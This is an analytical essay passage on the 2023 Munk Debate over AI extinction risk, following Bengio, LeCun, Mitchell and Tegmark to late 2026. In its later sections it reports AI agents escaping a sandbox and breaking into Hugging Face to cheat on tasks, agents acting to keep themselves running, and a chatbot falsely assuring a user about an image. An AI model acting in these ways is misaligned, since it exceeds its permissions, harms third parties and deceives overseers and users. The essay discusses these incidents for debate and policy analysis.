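Mitchell's argument about distraction was already familiar by June. In May Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, had asked people to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to attend to problems that experts had been warning about for years. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), published on the website of the research group fast.ai the day after the extinction statement, argued that if the industry leaders who signed the statement believed that existing AI systems or their immediate successors might wipe us out, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. That is a fair challenge to a chief executive who signs and carries on as before. It has less force against Bengio, who thought the danger might be decades away and preparing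 for it could take as long.

*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a late-June editorial in Nature, also argued that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. It added that such talk lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation. Both claims could be true even if the risk of extinction were real, so they are better arguments than saying that doomsday talk distracts from present risks. The claim about regulation is doubtful, though, because Tegmark and others who feared extinction were asking for strict regulation, like that for medicines.

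Byrnes answered that by this logic everything distracts from everything else, climate change from obesity and obesity from the attack on the US Capitol. Some of the problems also overlap, since nobody can easily see what happens inside a large trained model, which makes both recommendation algorithms and runaway AI harder to deal with. His main objection was that the argument assumes its conclusion. If AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, it deserves attention even if other causes get somewhat less, and if the chance is tiny, that alone is reason enough to ignore it.

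A reader objected that public attention is limited and that setting priorities matters. Byrnes agreed that money and careers spent on one cause are unavailable to others, but said the comparison again depends on how likely extinction is. He seems right about the resolution, because a statement can be true and still be a distraction, and Mitchell's point is better suited to a debate about budgets.

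Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, responded to the editorial in July. They counted *Nature* among the critics who wanted to dismiss the question or defer it to the distant future, just after it had reached the White House and Downing Street. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, published in *TIME* in August, rejected the choice between the two kinds of harm and argued that work on current problems could help prevent extinction. This is plausible where the problems overlap, as with models that nobody can inspect. It is less useful for deciding how to divide money between, say, work on biased hiring software and work on engineered viruses.

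### The format, the moderator and the resolution

Von Wendt found the moderator, Griffiths, very professional and, if anything, sympathetic to the Pro side. Byrnes counted Griffiths among those who argued vaguely about timelines and drifted into discussing policy. These judgements are compatible, because von Wendt was assessing Griffiths's fairness to both sides and Byrnes was concerned with whether the discussion stayed on the resolution. In a comment, Byrnes added that live debates are generally terrible for conveying anything of substance.

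Many viewers seem to have been disappointed. At the end of June, an AI newsletter reported a poll in which 60 per cent of people thought the debate was worth watching before they had seen it, but 66 per cent of those who had seen it thought it was not.

The resolution was part of the trouble, because someone who put the risk at one in a million could agree with both sides. *Munk Debate on AI* quotes Tegmark as saying that his side was only arguing that the risk "is not zero percent", and LeCun as calling it "negligible". The post proposes debating instead whether to slow down AI research, or whether to release the most advanced models openly. Either question would have brought more policy into the debate, and Byrnes wanted less, but the audience would have known what it was voting on. The post also favours a different second Con speaker, one who, like LeCun, thought human-level AI could easily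 be made safe, and who could explain how.

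## What the four debaters said and did afterwards, to December 2026

Bengio chose to work on AI safety after the debate. He had closed it by announcing that he would change his work and either stick to safe applications, such as healthcare and the environment, or work on safety itself, iNFOnews reported.

Two days after the debate, Yoshua Bengio published his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*. He said he had been hearing many arguments from different people and wanted to clarify them, first of all for himself, because he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry". Several of the 22 questions, which he wrote from a sceptic's point of view, match points LeCun and Mitchell had made, though his stated purpose was wider than answering them.

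### Bengio's poll and formula

Bengio began with a poll. Instead of guessing the chance of a catastrophe directly, he asked readers to estimate four probabilities, all on the assumption that regulation does not change in any way that matters:

- **PA:** within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford.
- **PB:** if so, somebody will deliberately tell such an AI to do something catastrophic.
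- **PC:** if so, somebody will instruct one in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned, for example with a strong goal of preserving itself.
- **PD:** if either of those things happens, existing defences will protect us.

The chance of a catastrophe is then roughly:

PA × (1 − (1 − PB) × (1 − PC)) × (1 − PD)

The middle part is the chance that somebody gives at least one of the two kinds of dangerous instruction. If PA, PB and PC are each 0.5 and PD is 0.8, the chance that nobody gives either instruction is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, so the middle part is 0.75. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.75 and by the 0.2 chance that the defences fail gives 0.075, or 7.5 per cent.

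This treats PB and PC as independent, which they probably aren't, since a society careless about one danger may well be careless about the other. But that makes only a modest difference, as the answer would be 5 per cent if the two dangerous instructions always came together and 10 per cent if they never did. PD matters much more, because raising it from 0.8 to 0.98 would cut the answer to 0.75 per cent.

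Mitchell would have objected to PA, since she thought superhuman AI was far off. LeCun would have set PC low, because he expected developers to make AI docile, and PD high, because he expected good people to have the more powerful AI. However, Bengio's wording of PD counts only existing defences, so it leaves out the defensive AI LeCun was relying on. The result is the chance of a catastrophe, which for Bengio included severe damage to democracy and human rights as well as extinction.

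He added that cutting access to superhuman AI by a factor of 1,000 would reduce the risk by almost as much. This is about right if everyone with access has the same small, independent chance of causing a disaster. In the example above, the risk would fall from 7.5 per cent to about 0.014 per cent, a factor of roughly 540. But the estimate assumes that the people who keep their access are no more dangerous than those who lose it. Cutting access would also do little about the route Tegmark called the most obvious, in which people lose control because of competition, since a few companies or armies are enough for that.

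### His answers to points that LeCun and Mitchell had made

The sceptic in the FAQ makes a version of LeCun's turbojet comparison, asking whether anyone could have worked out airplane safety rules before the Wright brothers. Bengio replied that he used to think the same, but that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had led him to cut his estimate for superhuman AI from 20–100 years to 5–20. He also pointed out that people had proposed controls on atomic power in the 1910s, and that rules on biological agents work without naming the exact pathogen. These examples show that people can write broad rules early, but not that the rules will be good. Bengio admitted that regulating a poorly understood danger poses "difficult dilemmas".

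Bengio also answered the question "If you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it", which is very close to what LeCun had told Griffiths. He said people can be greedy, malicious or wrong about what is safe. His example was the first atomic bomb test, in 1945, which went ahead although some thought a chain reaction might ignite the atmosphere. The example is well chosen because nobody involved wanted to destroy the world.

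LeCun had promised that good people would have the more powerful AI. Bengio agreed that AI could help with defence, but said that people would probably need safe and aligned AI first. His greatest concern was that somebody would find a better algorithm and suddenly have a system far ahead of all the others, leaving the defenders with nothing comparable, however many of them there were.

Bengio replied to Mitchell's point that AI systems are only tools by saying that systems trained by reward already have goals, and that a machine need not beat people at everything to be dangerous, since even a virus could destroy humanity. He took her worry about distraction more seriously, calling it "a very important point", but asked whether anyone should ignore future rises in sea level because climate change is already causing droughts. He thought attention to extinction was speeding up regulation that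 would also help with present harms.

He also mentioned that more than 100 professors had signed the extinction statement. This counts against the idea that the fear was only company marketing, although the professors could be wrong.

### From the Senate to LawZero

Bengio testified to the US Senate in July 2023. TWIML AI's *AI Sentience, Agency and Catastrophic Risk with Yoshua Bengio* (2023), an interview published that November, lists the title of his testimony as "the urgency to act against AI threats to democracy, society and national security". In the interview, he discussed banning systems whose safety was uncertain and investing public money in countermeasures.

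His later technical work grew from an idea in the FAQ. He was "quite confident" that people could build a superhuman AI that only answers questions and is safe because it has no goals. But he warned that anyone could write a program that uses its answers to pursue a goal, as hobbyists had just done with ChatGPT in a program called Auto-GPT.

In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). By July 2026 LawZero had published a formal safety case for an AI without goals of its own that would monitor other companies' models and block dangerous actions, according to Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026). This may protect the companies that choose to use it, but it does not stop others from turning a question-answering AI into an agent.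 For that reason, Bengio had written in 2023 that a safe method of building AI also needs laws to make people follow it.

Bengio's warnings became more urgent as the evidence changed. In September 2025 he briefed the UN Security Council on loss of control, malicious use and the concentration of power, according to a United Nations record. At the launch of the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which he chairs, he said that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (programs that act on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without authorisation.

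Bengio tried to explain such incidents in September, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026). Companies first train their models to imitate human writing, then train them by trial and error to reason, act in the world and behave in ways that human raters approve of. He argued that a system trained this way acts as though it were still earning rewards, and that staying in operation helps it earn them. He had made the same argument about survival to Griffiths in 2023, but now he was using it to explain actual incidents.

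He called these explanations hypotheses and gave another possible cause. People write a lot about survival and control, so a model that imitates them may pick up the same patterns. The right response depends on which cause matters more. Developers could perhaps filter the training text if imitation were the main problem, but if the behaviour comes from pursuing goals, it should get worse as the systems become more capable.

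Bengio addressed the Security Council again on 23 September and called for licences and compulsory liability insurance for the most advanced AI (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, 2026). Developers would have to show independent experts that a system was safe to train and to release. Tegmark had asked for something similar in 2023 when he compared AI to medicines, although a drug company can invent a product without approval and needs it only to sell the product.

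In October Bengio went further with an open letter published by the news site Transformer, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), which asked safety-minded staff to leave the leading AI companies. He admitted that he had long minimised his colleagues' warnings because he wanted to keep doing the work he loved. The obvious objection is that if the most worried people leave, the least worried will build the next model. Bengio acknowledged that insiders have more information and resources, but said that safety work at the companies was not slowing the race enough. This is reason to doubt how much good the insiders do, but it doesn't show that they would do more good outside.

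### LeCun

LeCun left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which builds "world models", systems meant to learn how the world works and predict what will happen next. The company is based on his view that large language models are a dead end. He repeated that view at a conference in July 2026, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), and had told Griffiths much the same three years earlier.

LeCun has not changed his opinion of the danger either. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reported that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He called the recent incidents "totally preventable" and blamed the companies. He said their sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents, were "leaky and horribly designed". He also called Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, "deluded", and said that warnings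 of extinction were the worst marketing campaign imaginable. Mitchell had called them great marketing in 2023, so the two Con speakers disagreed about this as well.

His explanation of the incidents fits poorly with what he told The Hub in 2023, when he said that people would run early systems in a sandbox and that dangerous machines were "not going to happen by default, just because we are careless". In 2026 he blamed careless design at one of the best-funded AI companies in the world. The incidents may have been preventable, but that is little comfort if the people responsible don't prevent them. Still, the breach supports another part of his case, since people noticed the failure and survived it, as engineers do when a test engine breaks.

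LeCun said the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", while Bengio told the Security Council that agents had acted against instructions. Both could be partly right. By Bengio's account, the agents escaped to cheat on tasks that people had given them, so they may have pursued the assigned goal by forbidden means. But that fits the alignment problem as Bengio had described it to Griffiths, and a better sandbox would not solve that problem, although it would contain the agents.

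On 12 October LeCun told reporters in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction and that, with proper safety standards, developing AI was safer than building jets. Park Ji-eun (2026) reported his remarks for the Korean news site iNews24. He also said developers could fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers. In 2023 he had called the same kind of model "intrinsically unsafe". His emphasis has changed, but the two statements are compatible if he meant that fine-tuning makes a model safer without making it fully controllable.

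### Mitchell

Mitchell continued to argue that people misjudge what AI systems can do. In a public discussion at Princeton with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, she described asking ChatGPT for a picture of a room without an elephant. It produced a picture with an elephant and assured her there wasn't one. *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, by Narayanan and Mitchell, records Narayanan's explanation that the chatbot sent the request to a separate image generator and could not see the result. The elephant is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT lacks common sense, but the false assurance is better evidence, because a sensible person would not vouch for a picture they had not seen.

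In a March 2026 interview, she also discussed an AI test that she had once liked and now had mixed feelings about (Riley, 2026, *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*). In August, she explained in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) why AI doesn't "think" or "reason" as people do and how researchers could measure it better. She may well be right, but this does not settle the resolution, because a program can break into a company's computers without thinking as a person does.

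### Tegmark

Tegmark continued to campaign through the Future of Life Institute, which began grading the leading AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* in December 2024. In October 2025 the institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which Bengio and Hinton signed. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. Unlike the six-month pause proposed in the earlier letter, the ban had no fixed end date, but it would leave companies free to improve ordinary AI products.

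In 2023 Tegmark thought more wisdom would probably follow once the heads of AI companies had signed the extinction statement. But in a letter of October 2026, Bengio wrote that Altman, Amodei and Hassabis have often spoken about the risk "and yet have not done enough to address it".

### The forecasts of 2023 and the record

Only some of what the debaters said in June 2023 came with a date.

| Claim in June 2023 | Falls due | Position in December 2026 |
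|---|---|---|
| Tegmark: many people expect superhuman AI within two years or even one | June 2025 | The forecast he passed on failed |
| LeCun: autoregressive language models will disappear within five years | June 2028 | Not yet due, but doing badly |
| Bengio: superhuman AI will take 5 to 20 years | 2028 to 2043 | Not yet due |
| LeCun: AI will improve gradually, without a sudden leap to superintelligence | No date | Holds so far |
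| Mitchell: nobody would give unchecked autonomy and resources to an AI without common sense | No date | In doubt |

Tegmark was reporting other people's expectations, perhaps accurately. But he used the forecast to argue that the danger was imminent, so it matters that it was wrong. He had told Griffiths that superhuman AI would by definition be better than people at all jobs, and no such system existed in June 2025. His argument that governments should not wait another ten years doesn't depend on the exact date.

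Bengio gave his range as a 95 per cent confidence interval. He defined superhuman AI more loosely than Tegmark, as AI that outperforms people on "a vast array of tasks", so it is harder to say when it has arrived. In July 2026 he told UN News (2026) that AI was approaching or surpassing human abilities in many domains. Even LeCun, who said in Seoul that AI mostly replays what people already know, made an exception for mathematics and software. If these abilities already meet Bengio's definition, his range, which began in 2028, was too late, but on a stricter reading it is too early to judge.

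LeCun has 18 months left on his bet. Bengio's description of how companies train their models suggests that LeCun will lose, because training still begins with imitating human text. LeCun expected systems that could reason and plan to replace language models. He was right that the models of 2023 lacked something important, but so far developers have trained language models to do a good deal of reasoning and planning instead of abandoning them.

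Mitchell's claim is harder to judge because of its conditions. She said nobody would give "unchecked autonomy and resources" to an AI that lacked a common-sense understanding of people. Bengio noted in the FAQ that people were already letting Auto-GPT, which ran on a model that Mitchell thought lacked such understanding, act independently on the internet. But they gave it few resources, so this was not quite what she had ruled out.

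The agents of 2026 are a better test of Mitchell's views. In February, Bengio pointed to the rapid rise of agents that can work on their own for extended periods, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026). Either these agents have common sense, and Mitchell was too pessimistic about what machines could learn, or they lack it and companies are giving them a lot of autonomy anyway. She can still reply that this autonomy has limits, since OpenAI meant to contain the agents that broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI's checks failed, which in practice can be as dangerous as having no checks.

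She had objected to the CAPTCHA story of 2023 on the grounds that a person had been guiding the model. That objection doesn't apply to this breach, which OpenAI's agents carried out on their own.

Griffiths had also asked Mitchell whether people might gradually hand over their decisions to machines because machines made better ones. She did not expect AI to become capable and autonomous enough for that in the near future. AI still hasn't replaced people in every part of life, but agents can now work alone for long periods, which makes her answer less secure than it was in 2023.
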